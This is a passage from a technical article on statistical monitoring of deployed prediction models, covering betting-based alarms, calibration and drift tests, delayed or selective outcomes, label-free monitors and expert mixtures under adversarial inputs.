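These calculations assume that the challenger starts betting just as the model deteriorates. If it starts earlier, a challenger that forecasts 0.7 loses an average of 0.116 nats per case while the model is right 90% of the time. After 10,000 stable cases the loss is 1,163 nats, and the £1 has shrunk to about 10⁻⁵⁰⁵ of a pound. To trigger the alarm, the challenger must recover this loss and gain another 3.0 nats. At 0.154 nats per case, that takes about 7,590 cases on which the model is overconfident, instead of 20.

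The simplest remedy is to restart with £1 on a fixed schedule, such as every month. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5% in each month, but the limit rises to 46% over a year.

Another remedy is to start a new bet before every case. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a result of the statistician Gary Lorden from 1971, in which a separate test begins at each moment and the first one to reject raises the alarm. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, develop this idea for e-processes. In one version, a new challenger arrives with £1 before each case, and the bank adds up everyone's capital:

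D(i) = [D(i − 1) + 1] × q(x)/p(x).

If the forecasts are true, the bets are fair and the expected total equals the number of pounds paid in, which is the number of cases so far. Shin and colleagues call a process an e-detector if its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of cases by then. If the bank raises an alarm when D reaches 10,000, the average number of cases before a false alarm is therefore at least 10,000.

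This guarantee is weaker than Ville's, because false alarms will normally happen eventually. In return, the delay no longer grows with the length of the stable phase. The challenger who arrives just as the example model becomes overconfident needs about 60 cases to gain the 9.2 nats that bring him to £10,000. A bank with a million payments a day would need a higher threshold, since one false alarm per 10,000 cases would mean 100 a day. A threshold of £1 billion allows one false alarm per 1,000 days on average, and the challenger still reaches it within about 135 cases.

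Shin and colleagues also describe a version that follows only the richest challenger. The logarithm of that challenger's wealth is a cumulative excess loss that resets to zero whenever it becomes negative. At the same threshold, this version never raises an alarm before the total does, so they recommend the total unless the bank knows enough about normal conditions to set a lower threshold for this version.

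Mixing over start times preserves the stronger guarantee. The bank divides a single £1 in advance among all future challengers, giving 1/(k(k + 1)) to the one who starts at case k. The shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1. The combined capital is an e-process, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays at 5%. However, the challenger who starts at case 10,001 receives about a hundred-millionth of a pound and must gain 21.4 nats to raise the alarm, which takes about 140 overconfident cases. The delay increases with the logarithm of the starting time, so after a million stable cases it would be about 200 cases.

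| Betting scheme | Alarm when capital reaches | Guarantee if the forecasts are true | Overconfident cases needed after 10,000 stable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bet from the first case | £20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 7,590 |
| New £1 before every case | £10,000 | At least 10,000 cases on average before a false alarm | 60 |
| One £1 divided over start times | £20 | At most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | 140 |

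For most banks the second scheme is probably better, because an occasional false alarm takes little more than an afternoon of an engineer's time. The third suits alarms that trigger something expensive, such as switching the model off. If the bank updates the model, the bet has to start again in any case.

### Four hypotheses that an alarm can reject

An alarm is evidence against the specific hypothesis being tested, and published monitoring methods test different hypotheses. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should test separately for changes in the data and for loss of performance. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

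The table applies four distinct hypotheses to the example model: that the forecasts are true, that calibration is stable, that the data are exchangeable, and that the mean loss is below a limit, here 0.4 nats per case.

| Situation | Forecasts true | Calibration stable | Data exchangeable | Mean loss below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 0.9, right 90% of the time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
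| Becomes overconfident: says 0.9, right 70% | No | No | No | No |
| Cases become harder: says 0.7, right 70% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cases become easier: says 0.98, right 98% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overconfident since launch | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The model is calibrated in the harder phase, so an engineer who wants to know whether to trust its stated probabilities should not investigate that phase as a fault, but one who has promised customers a certain level of performance should. All four kinds of test need recorded outcomes, and monitoring with few or no outcomes is a separate problem.

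### Are the forecasts true?

The bet against a challenger tests this hypothesis directly. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) constructs a similar bet for forecasts of continuous quantities such as temperature. If the forecasts are right, the positions of the outcomes within their forecast distributions are uniform between 0 and 1. The challenger estimates the actual distribution of these positions from past cases, and the capital is multiplied by the estimated density at the next position. The uniform density is 1, so this multiplier is again q(x)/p(x).

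The test considers only the positions, so it is more lenient than the full hypothesis. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecaster who averages the correct bell curve with a copy shifted up or down by one unit at random. These forecasts are never correct, but the errors cancel and the positions are uniform, so the bet has no expected profit.

Making the test valid at any stopping time reduced its power surprisingly little in their simulations. With 360 forecasts and a 5% error rate, the bets were better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard fixed-sample test, at detecting forecasts that were too wide or too narrow, and worse at detecting biased ones. In this comparison, the bets could stop as soon as they reached the threshold. When judged only by their final capital, they were weaker than the standard tests.

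Their study of 22 German weather stations shows why stopping early matters. They corrected forecasts from a European weather model using data up to 2008, then tested the corrected forecasts on data up to March 2014. For 24-hour wind forecasts at Schwerin, the capital exceeded 10 million by the end of 2011, which was overwhelming evidence against calibration. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction at that point. The challenger kept betting on the old bias, and the capital had fallen almost to zero by the end of the record. Because the opposite biases nearly cancelled, the positions over the whole period looked close to uniform, and a single test in 2014 would probably have found nothing wrong.

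The capital can fall because the challenger's probabilities have become worse than the model's, even if the model has not recovered. On the North Sea island of Helgoland, the capital for temperature forecasts usually rose in the first half of each year but not in the second, because the forecasts' bias was seasonal. Forecasters could use this pattern to correct the bias.

Forecasts for two or three days ahead complicate the bet because each forecast is due before the previous one's outcome is known. Arnold and colleagues ran two or three interleaved bets and averaged them, which generally made the test less powerful.

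### Has calibration changed?

A model that has always been slightly overconfident will eventually fail a test of whether its forecasts are true. Its owner may already know about the flaw and want an alarm only if it changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) introduces PITMonitor for this purpose. PITMonitor uses the same positions as Arnold and colleagues but tests only whether their distribution stays the same, whatever that distribution is.

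PITMonitor ranks each new position among all positions so far to get the conformal p-values described earlier. A histogram of past ranks supplies the challenger's probabilities for the next rank, and a mixture over start times limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The null hypothesis therefore assumes only that the positions are exchangeable, so the inputs can change without causing an alarm if the forecasts adjust correctly.

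Farran tested it on 10,000 artificial streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. With a 5% limit, it raised false alarms in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for a change that began in a small region of the inputs and then spread.

ADWIN, the adaptive window described earlier, did better on every measure, with delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases and false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. Farran points out that ADWIN limits false alarms within each window but not over an unlimited stream. This gives PITMonitor an advantage, but 2,500 stable cases are too few to show how much it matters. Several other detectors, run with their default settings, raised false alarms in about 90% of streams or more, so an engineer should at least test a detector on stable data before relying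 on it.

PITMonitor also raises alarms when calibration improves, so somebody has to inspect the positions after an alarm. It becomes less sensitive after a long stable period, for two reasons. The histogram takes longer to reflect a new pattern when it already contains many old ranks. Positions from after the change also join the comparison group, so later positions look less unusual. A change missed at first may become harder to detect.

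### Are the data exchangeable?

A conformal test martingale tracks the capital of a challenger who bets against exchangeability. The bet is that the cases' conformal p-values will not be uniform. For example, the challenger might expect mostly small p-values after a change, meaning that new cases are unusual, and the capital grows if this is right. Ville's inequality limits false alarms as before, but a false alarm is now one raised while the data are still exchangeable.

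This is the wrong hypothesis to test if the bank cares only about harmful changes. Prinster and colleagues showed this with a medical spending survey, changing the mix of people after 500 test cases. A neural network produced prediction intervals that were supposed to contain 90% of outcomes. After the change, the intervals contained a larger share of outcomes and so were safer, but the standard conformal martingale still raised an alarm.

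Their method, WATCH, tests a weaker hypothesis. It estimates how much more or less common each kind of input has become and weights past cases accordingly before computing the ranks. The capital then stays low if the inputs have changed as estimated and the relation between input and outcome has stayed the same. In the medical spending experiment, WATCH adapted its intervals and raised no alarm. With photographs, it raised no alarm for mild changes in brightness but did for severe ones.

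WATCH runs a second martingale on the inputs alone to help diagnose the cause of an alarm. If both martingales raise an alarm, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the weights to correct. If only the main one does, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory. In the first four versions of their paper, they claimed that the weighted p-values are independent under the hypothesis being tested, which the bets need in order to be fair. They then found a counterexample with only three observations, in which each p-value is uniform but the second helps to predict the third. A challenger could use that dependence to make money even though the hypothesis is true, so Ville's inequality would no longer apply.

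The fifth version adds a condition called bag sufficiency, which allows each new case to depend on which cases came before but not on their order. A stream in which one fraud makes another more likely immediately afterwards violates it. Independent cases satisfy it, and the covariate-shift hypothesis in the experiments assumes independence, so Prinster and colleagues say their practical claims and experimental results still stand.

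### Is the mean loss too high?

Podkopaev and Ramdas objected that tests of exchangeability react to harmless shifts, so they proposed monitoring the loss itself and raising an alarm only if it rises by more than a chosen tolerance. Their method uses a holdout set collected before launch to compute an upper confidence bound on the model's expected loss. It then updates a lower bound on the average expected loss since launch, and raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerance.

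The lower bound must remain valid however often the bank checks it. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a general method for constructing such bounds. The tester runs an e-process against every candidate value and keeps the candidates whose e-process has stayed below 20. By Ville's inequality, the true value remains in this set at all times with probability at least 95%. Statisticians call this series of sets a confidence sequence.

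In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and tested whether a neural network's error rate rose by more than 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits within the image consistently caused an alarm, although to a person it looks like the least harmful distortion. In another experiment, they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently reduced the coverage of a classifier's prediction sets by more than the 5 points they tolerated.

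The lower bound concerns the average since launch, so, like any whole-history average, it reacts slowly to a recent failure. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, therefore test whether the expected loss has stayed below the limit at every step. Their capital evolves as

M(i) = M(i − 1) × [1 + λ(ℓ − ε)],

where ℓ is the latest loss, ε is the limit and λ is the stake, which may depend only on earlier losses. If the expected loss is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most 1.

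With a limit of 0.4 nats and a stake of 0.65, a correct prediction in the example model's overconfident phase multiplies the capital by 0.81, and an error multiplies it by 2.24. The average gain is 0.093 nats per case, so the alarm comes after about 32 cases. In the harder phase, where the model correctly assigns a probability of 0.7, the same bet raises an alarm after about 28 cases. A challenger that also forecasts 0.7 would win nothing from the model in that phase, because the model's probabilities are correct.

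Timans and colleagues tested their method on satellite images of buildings and land use. They trained a classifier on the first 11 years and monitored it over the last five. In that period, its prediction sets missed the right answer less often at first, then more and more often. Raising an alarm whenever the plain average crossed the limit produced false alarms. Among the methods that controlled false alarms, their betting method was the fastest. It takes longer to detect a change that comes late, because early losses reduce its capital. They suggest using only a window of recent cases, which speeds up detection but increases the risk of false alarms.

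WATCH raised the alarm sooner than the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas in experiments where the relationship between input and outcome changed. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, Prinster and colleagues measured average delays of 116, 190 and 173 cases for WATCH on three datasets, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the other method. The difference was much smaller when both methods used restarts and allowed one false alarm per 20,000 cases on average, and on one dataset it disappeared. Some of the difference arises because WATCH tests for a change, while the other method tests for a rise in average loss, and evidence of a change can accumulate sooner.

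### Why log-loss causes trouble here

Podkopaev and Ramdas require the loss to be bounded, and they give log-loss as an example of an unbounded one. The bound matters because a sample can miss a rare but enormous loss. Suppose one case in a million has a loss of 10 million nats. These cases add 10 nats to the expected loss, but 99% of samples of 10,000 cases would contain none of them. Without further assumptions, the bank therefore cannot use a holdout set to put an upper bound on the model's expected log-loss before launch.

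The bank can clip the probabilities or monitor another loss. If it clips them at a minimum of 0.001, the loss is at most 6.9 nats, and dividing by that maximum puts it on the scale from 0 to 1 that Timans and colleagues use. Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the error rate and the Brier score instead of log-loss. With either choice, the test concerns the mean of the clipped or substituted loss rather than the original log-loss.

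An alarm against a fixed limit doesn't require an upper bound on the loss. Log-loss is never negative, so with a stake below 1/ε the multiplier in the formula above stays positive, and its expected value is at most 1 whenever the mean loss is within the limit. A very large loss just makes the capital jump. The bank does need an upper bound to show that the mean loss is low, or to compare it with a mean estimated from a holdout set.

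Bets between forecasters avoid the problem because they do not estimate a mean. The expected multiplier is 1 under the model's own forecasts, however extreme those forecasts are. If an outcome occurs that the model gave a probability of zero, the capital becomes infinite, which is appropriate because the outcome refutes the forecast. The challenger should never assign a probability of zero, since it would lose all the capital it had bet if that outcome occurred. Arnold and colleagues prevent this by keeping part of the capital out of each bet.

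An e-detector can also monitor a mean without any forecasts. Shin and colleagues applied one to the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, using the points difference in each game from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no game would be won or lost by more than 80 points, and tested whether the team's average was still −1 or lower. They set the detector to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms, and it signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

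### Is the challenger actually better?

When a challenger reaches £20, the bank has evidence that the model's forecasts are not all true, but not that the challenger's are better. Suppose the model says 0.9, the challenger says 0.7, and the outcome occurs 82% of the time. The model has a slightly lower expected loss, 0.501 nats against 0.509, yet the challenger's capital has roughly an 80% chance of reaching £20 at some point. Ville's inequality does not limit this chance, because it applies only if the model's forecasts are true.

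Deciding whether to replace the model requires testing a different hypothesis, that the model has scored at least as well as the challenger on average. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), by Choe and Ramdas, provides confidence sequences for the average difference in score, and e-processes for testing whether either forecaster has scored better on average. They compared the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on Major League Baseball games and found that the odds had been better on average. This result concerns games already played, so using it to choose a forecaster for next season requires assuming that next season will be similar.

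*Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the comparison to many forecasters. It keeps a set of those that the evidence has not yet ruled out as among the best. The paper applies this method to forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and wind gusts. Its e-processes require extreme differences in loss to be rare or impossible. Log-loss meets this requirement if every forecaster's probabilities stay above a common floor.

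A bank with many candidate replacements also has to allow for one of them doing well by luck. If it runs 50 challengers with £1 each and reacts when any of them reaches £20, the 5% guarantee no longer holds. Raising the threshold by 3.9 nats, to £1,000, restores it. In the overconfident phase, the challenger that predicts 0.7 would then need about 45 cases instead of 20.

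## When outcomes come late, selectively or never

Prequential scoring needs an outcome for every forecast it scores, and many outcomes take a long time to arrive. A cardholder may not notice a fraudulent payment for weeks. A lender that grants a one-year loan has to wait a year to be sure that the borrower has repaid it, and it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### Late outcomes

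When outcomes arrive late, the monitoring program keeps each forecast in a queue until its outcome is known. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) explains that the score uses the forecast the model made when the case arrived. A model that keeps learning could later make a better forecast for the same case, using outcomes that have since arrived for similar cases, but the lender has already acted on the original forecast.

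The score therefore describes the model at the time it made those forecasts. If outcomes arrive d cases late, an alarm that would have taken 20 cases takes d + 20. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that the average is out of date but not biased if neither the model nor the outcome affects which outcomes arrive and when. But the lag alone can make monitoring useless. In a simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), when outcomes arrived at once, a detector set to detect a 5% drop in precision raised an alarm soon after performance began to fall. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in mental health, it raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

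With loans, the outcome does affect the delay, because a default can happen at any time but full repayment usually comes at the end. Suppose the example model gives each of 1,000 one-year loans a 0.9 chance of repayment, and 100 of them default, spread evenly over the year. After six months the lender knows of 50 defaults and no full repayments. If it scores only those 50 loans, the average loss is 2.303 nats. If it also counts the other 950 as repaid, the average is 0.215 nats. The correct average, known at the end of the year, is 0.325 nats.

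The lender can avoid both errors by scoring each month's loans together once the full year has passed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) leaves the latest loans out of its experiments for a similar reason, since a recent loan appears in its data only if it ended early. Scoring a fraud detector also requires a fixed waiting period, because nobody reports an honest payment. The bank might count a payment as honest after 90 days without a complaint.

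Delay also invalidates the tests described earlier, which assume that each outcome is known before the next forecast. With one-year loans, a recession can cause defaults among loans granted at any time in the previous twelve months, and none of those forecasts could use the others' outcomes. Suppose a lender grants one loan a month, and the correlation between two forecast errors falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the gap between the loans' starting dates grows from zero to twelve months. The variance of the average error is then about 12 times what the Z statistic assumes, so a correct model will often produce a Z of 3.5.

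Bets go wrong in the same way. Imagine two loans granted before either outcome is known, each with a 0.9 chance of repayment. The economy decides both, so either both borrowers repay or, with probability 0.1, both default. A challenger who forecasts 0.7 multiplies the capital by 3 × 3 = 9 if they default and by 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.605 if they repay. The expected multiplier is

0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.605 = 1.44.

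The challenger makes an average profit of 44% against forecasts that were correct when the model issued them, so Ville's inequality no longer limits false alarms.

The usual fix is to interleave several streams of bets, as Arnold and colleagues did for forecasts a few days ahead. With one loan a month and a year's delay, the lender runs twelve streams, one for January loans, one for February loans, and so on. The bets within each stream are fair again. If each stream starts with £1 and the lender raises an alarm when any of them reaches £240, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 12/240, or 5%.

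This repair works well for short delays. With three streams and a threshold of £60, the challenger that forecasts 0.7 needs about 80 overconfident cases instead of 20. With twelve streams it needs about 430, which would take 36 years at one loan a month.

Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, show that a plain average of the streams' capital can lose its guarantee, because the tester may use information that some of the bets ignored to decide when to stop. Their example is a conformal martingale, which bets on ranks and ignores the raw data. They ran it on random sequences of zeros and ones, for which the hypothesis under test was true, and stopped at the first run of five zeros. The average capital at that point was 1.39, although an e-process should average at most 1.

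Their solution is to take the highest capital each stream has reached and shrink it with a function called an adjuster before averaging. One valid adjuster takes the square root and subtracts 1, so £441 counts as £20. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* had earlier used a related method to compare two forecasters whose outcomes arrive late.

A lender that cannot wait decades has to assume more about its loans. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that a single stream is enough if the errors are independent and the delays are unrelated to the outcomes. The tester fixes the stake before seeing each batch and updates the capital in the order outcomes arrive. Independence may be a reasonable assumption for questions that different customers ask a search tool, which is close to the paper's setting, but it is much less reasonable for loans in a recession.

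### Outcomes for some cases only

When a decision determines which outcomes become known, researchers speak of selective labels. Lenders see repayment only for the loans they grant. Medical statisticians have studied the same problem since at least the 1980s as verification bias, which, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, arises when only some patients get the test that settles a diagnosis. (A decision can also change the outcome itself, which is a separate problem.)

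Selective labels can make a failing model look better. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans. Half are salaried and have a 99% chance of repaying, and half are self-employed and have an 81% chance. The model predicts a 90% chance for everyone, and the lender accepts anyone with a prediction of at least 80%, so the lender observes every outcome. Then a data feed breaks, and the model starts predicting 40% for self-employed applicants. The lender now refuses them all.

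| | Loss on salaried | Loss on self-employed | Average on loans granted | Average on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.127 | 0.523 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| After the fault | 0.127 | 0.839 (unseen) | 0.127 | 0.483 |

The recorded log-loss falls by more than half while the loss over all applicants rises by almost half. Comparing the model with a reference forecaster would not reveal the fault, because the lender can score the reference only on the same loans.

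The forecasts for refused applicants limit how large or small the missing loss can be. At a forecast of 0.4, each refused applicant would have added 0.511 nats by defaulting or 0.916 by repaying, so the average loss over all applicants must lie between 0.319 and 0.522. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for a model's worst losses and shows which further outcomes would narrow them most for a given cost.

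Inverse-probability weighting can recover the full average if the lender still accepts some applicants of every kind. Suppose it accepts one in ten of the self-employed at random, which gives 50 loans. The method divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, so each of these loans counts for ten applicants:

(500 × 0.127 + 50 × 0.839/0.1) / 1,000 = 0.483.

The plain average over the 550 loans would be 0.192.

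Weighting requires that the decision to grant a loan depend only on recorded features. If a loan officer also relies on an impression from the interview, accepted and refused applicants with the same file may differ in ways that weighting can't correct. Every kind of applicant must also have some chance of acceptance. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a strict cut-off on the model's own score, which gives applicants below it no chance of acceptance, so there are no observed losses for them that could be reweighted.

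Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, extend the method to a model that is about to move to a new population, such as the patients of another hospital. They also multiply each loss by the ratio of how common such cases are in the new population to how common they are in the old one. This also requires that the old population include every kind of case found in the new one, and that outcomes relate to inputs in the same way in both. In tests on intensive-care records, their estimates were closer to the true loss than those of methods that corrected only for selection or only for the change in population. But they acknowledge that the data cannot be used to test directly whether outcomes relate to inputs in the same way in both populations, or whether selection depended only on recorded features.

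Small acceptance probabilities make the weighted average erratic, especially with log-loss. If the lender accepted an applicant who had a 1 in 100 chance of acceptance, and the loss on that loan were 13.8 nats, this one case would add 1.38 nats to the average over 1,000 applicants.

A random audit avoids the need to guess the probabilities. The lender picks at random a fixed share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, grants them loans, and records the share. The 50 loans in the example could be such an audit. About 40 of the borrowers would repay, whereas the model's forecasts imply 20, so the fault would be obvious, but the lender would have to absorb about ten defaults. It would also still have to wait a year for the results, and if many of the chosen applicants turned the loan down, the sample would no longer be random. For a hospital, an audit may mean only an extra test for some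 patients, but it would be much harder to justify if it meant withholding treatment.

Without an audit, the lender has to fill in the missing outcomes from another source. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) adds refused applicants to the evaluation and averages over many random draws of their outcomes, using assumed probabilities. Its sensitivity analysis suggests that the larger sample usually helps more than errors in those probabilities hurt. The probabilities should not come from the model under test, though. If the lender drew outcomes for the self-employed at the model's own rate of 40%, the model would appear perfectly calibrated on them, with a loss of 0.673 nats instead of 0.839.

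### Monitoring without outcomes

Some monitors use no outcomes from deployment. They replace the missing losses with a quantity computed from the inputs and the model, so they cannot detect a change that affects only how outcomes depend on inputs. Suppose the example model enters its overconfident phase while its inputs stay the same as before. Its forecasts are also unchanged, so the monitor receives the same data as if nothing were wrong. It will raise alarms only at its false-alarm rate, however many cases it processes. Methods without outcomes must therefore assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes is stable, or that it changes only in ways that are detectable from the inputs.

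The simplest substitute for the missing loss is the loss implied by the model's own forecasts, which is accurate only if those forecasts are calibrated. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a widely used open-source version of this estimate and warns that it usually overestimates performance after the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. In the example model's overconfident phase, the estimated loss would be 0.325 nats, while the true loss is 0.765.

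Many engineers watch for drift in the inputs instead. Leest and colleagues cite two earlier studies of how engineers monitor models and say that drift measures correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance. They did not measure the correlation themselves, but one of their cases illustrates the weak link. They simulated faults in a model that predicts which subscribers to a music service will leave. In the sixth week, a failure to look up user profiles affected a substantial share of cases, yet repairing it would have improved performance very little. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, a drift monitor on 22 input features raised occasional alarms even before any drift, and the alarms bore no relation to the size of the drift.

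Leest and colleagues propose reproducing the observed shift on older cases with known outcomes and measuring the model's performance there. But different causes can produce the same shift. If the music service records less listening, its users may really be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Or a failed lookup may have filled the records with zeros even though the users have not changed. The table shows the average error when two existing methods estimated the model's F1 score, a measure between 0 and 1 that combines the share of its warnings that are right with the share of departures it catches.

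| What changed | Assuming no change in performance | Reweighting old cases | Matching new cases to old outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed lookup | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption about the cause was right. Leest and colleagues therefore use records from the data pipeline, such as whether a lookup succeeded, to recreate the faults in the old data. They then reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only features the faults did not affect.

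They tested this on 12 benchmark datasets and three datasets ordered in time, with simulated faults. It usually gave the smallest errors. When data were missing in the music case, the average error in estimated accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 13.5 when assuming no change. On loan defaults, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1. They assumed that the engineers had correctly identified each fault, although performance estimates still improved when the engineers had identified only some of the faults.

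The method's worst error came in the eighth week of the music case, where outcomes arrived 37 days late. The share of users leaving nearly doubled from the week before, and the model's performance fell sharply, but the method's estimate of it did not. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause. The same error would have occurred if users' reasons for leaving had changed without a matching change in the recorded features.

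In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. Their monitor tracks the share of cases with a predicted error above some threshold, and raises an alarm when an anytime-valid lower bound shows that this share has risen. The second model can be quite inaccurate, because it only has to separate large errors from small ones. In tests on four tabular datasets, it explained at most about a quarter of the variation in the errors. Even so, the monitor caught 83% of the shifts that the same test would have caught with the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average predicted error instead caught 67% of those shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false.

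The results were weaker on real census data, where the first model predicted people's incomes. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model on each US state's 2014 data and applied it to the other states and to later years. The monitor caught 48% of harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. Its limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that cases with small errors but large predicted errors do not become more common. This assumption does not help the monitor find errors that the second model fails to predict.

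Disagreement between models is another possible sign of trouble. Models that fit the same training data about equally well tend to agree on familiar cases and differ on unfamiliar ones. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this in a monitor called D3M, a neural network whose last layer represents many plausible versions of the model. D3M draws predictions from these versions, finds the largest share of cases on which any one version disagrees with the main model, and raises an alarm if this share is unusually high compared with held-out cases from before launch. After launch, it needs neither outcomes nor the training data.

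The table gives the share of runs in which D3M detected a harmful shift, with the false-alarm rate limited to 10%.

| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, new hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Everyday photographs, new collection | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides, new hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

An older disagreement method, Detectron, did better in most of these tests, but it needs the training data and must retrain models during deployment. D3M's results also varied a lot between runs. On the heart disease data with 50 cases, the standard deviation was 33 percentage points, which Nguyen and colleagues admit is a weakness.

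They also used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added older ones, its performance fell and D3M detected the change. Both results fit the theory, which assumes that the correct answer for a given input is the same before and after launch. If a new treatment saved patients who would previously have died, the models could all make the same wrong predictions.

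### Adding a few true outcomes

Even a small number of true outcomes removes the need for that assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine them with guesses from a second model. In its basic form, their estimate is

average loss against guessed outcomes, on cases without true ones
+ average of (true loss − loss against guessed outcomes), on cases with true ones.

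The second line corrects the bias in the first. Suppose the guesses always agree with the example model in its overconfident phase. The loss against them is 0.105 nats, while the average true loss is 0.765. The expected correction is 0.660, which brings the total to the true loss. Useless guesses like these don't bias the estimate, but they don't make it more precise either. Good guesses make it more precise because the difference left to estimate from the true outcomes is small and steady. The method also weights the guesses by how useful they have been recently.

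In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave the monitor one true outcome and 15 cases without outcomes at each step, and allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. In the first test, they added increasing noise to photographs, and the classifier's average error since launch crossed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true outcomes raised one at about step 800. A monitor that used no true outcomes never raised an alarm. In the second test, a small language model was given harder questions from step 200, and its average error crossed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the guesses and step 530 without them. A stronger model made better guesses, and the alarm came earlier, at about step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with 509 with a small open model.

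The guesses therefore cut the delay by a fifth in the first test and about an eighth in the second, so most of the benefit came from the single true outcome at each step. The method requires a loss between 0 and 1, so raw log-loss is again unsuitable. The cases with true outcomes must also be a random sample of current cases. A lender could get such a sample from a random audit, but with one-year loans, even the newest audited outcomes would describe applicants from a year ago.

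## Users who choose their inputs to make the model fail

Fraudsters and spammers shift the data on purpose. They repeat whatever gets past the model and drop whatever doesn't, so the inputs, and sometimes the reported outcomes, depend on how the model behaves. Some guarantees still apply because they hold for every possible sequence of cases, including those an opponent chooses.

### Combining forecasters

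Suppose the bank has N forecasters, such as ten versions of its fraud detector, and does not know which will do best. A Bayesian mixture starts by giving each a weight of 1/N, and its forecast is the weighted average of theirs. After each outcome, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

The probability that the mixture gives to the whole sequence of outcomes is the average of the N probabilities that the forecasters gave it. An average of N positive numbers is at least 1/N of the largest, so

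P(mixture) ≥ P(best forecaster) / N.

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

mixture's cumulative log-loss ≤ best forecaster's cumulative log-loss + ln N.

Regret is the gap between the mixture's loss and that of the best single forecaster. With ten forecasters it is at most 2.3 nats in total, or 0.0002 nats per case after 10,000 cases. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, prove this bound and stress that the proof makes no assumptions about how the data arise, so the bound holds even if an opponent reads every forecast before choosing the outcome. They also point out a drawback. The mixture can never beat the best single forecaster, because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

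A reference forecaster can fail more badly than the deployed model and so make the model look good. Using a mixture that includes the model as the reference limits this effect. With a mixture of ten forecasters, the model's cumulative excess loss can never fall below −2.3 nats.

But regret only compares the mixture with its best forecaster. Suppose all ten forecasters learned from last year's payments, and fraudsters have since changed their methods so much that each forecaster gives 0.9 and is right 10% of the time. Each loses 2.083 nats per case, and so does the mixture, although its regret is zero. A small regret shows that the bank combined its forecasters well, even if all of them are bad. The bank can set an absolute limit by adding an eleventh forecaster that always gives 0.5. After n cases, the mixture's average loss then cannot exceed 0.693 nats by more than 2.4/n. This limit is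 weak, since a forecaster that treats every case as a coin toss also loses 0.693 nats, but it holds whatever inputs the fraudsters choose.

### When the best forecaster changes

Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, set a harder standard. Their comparator, chosen in hindsight, switches forecasters k times and uses the best one in each of the resulting k + 1 stretches. To compete with it, their fixed-share algorithm adds a step to the mixture. After each case, it takes a fraction α of every forecaster's weight and divides the collected weight equally among them all. A forecaster that has done badly for months therefore keeps enough weight to recover quickly when conditions suit it again.

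The proof is much the same as before, except that the mixture now averages over sequences of forecasters. Koolen and de Rooij show that the regret is at most

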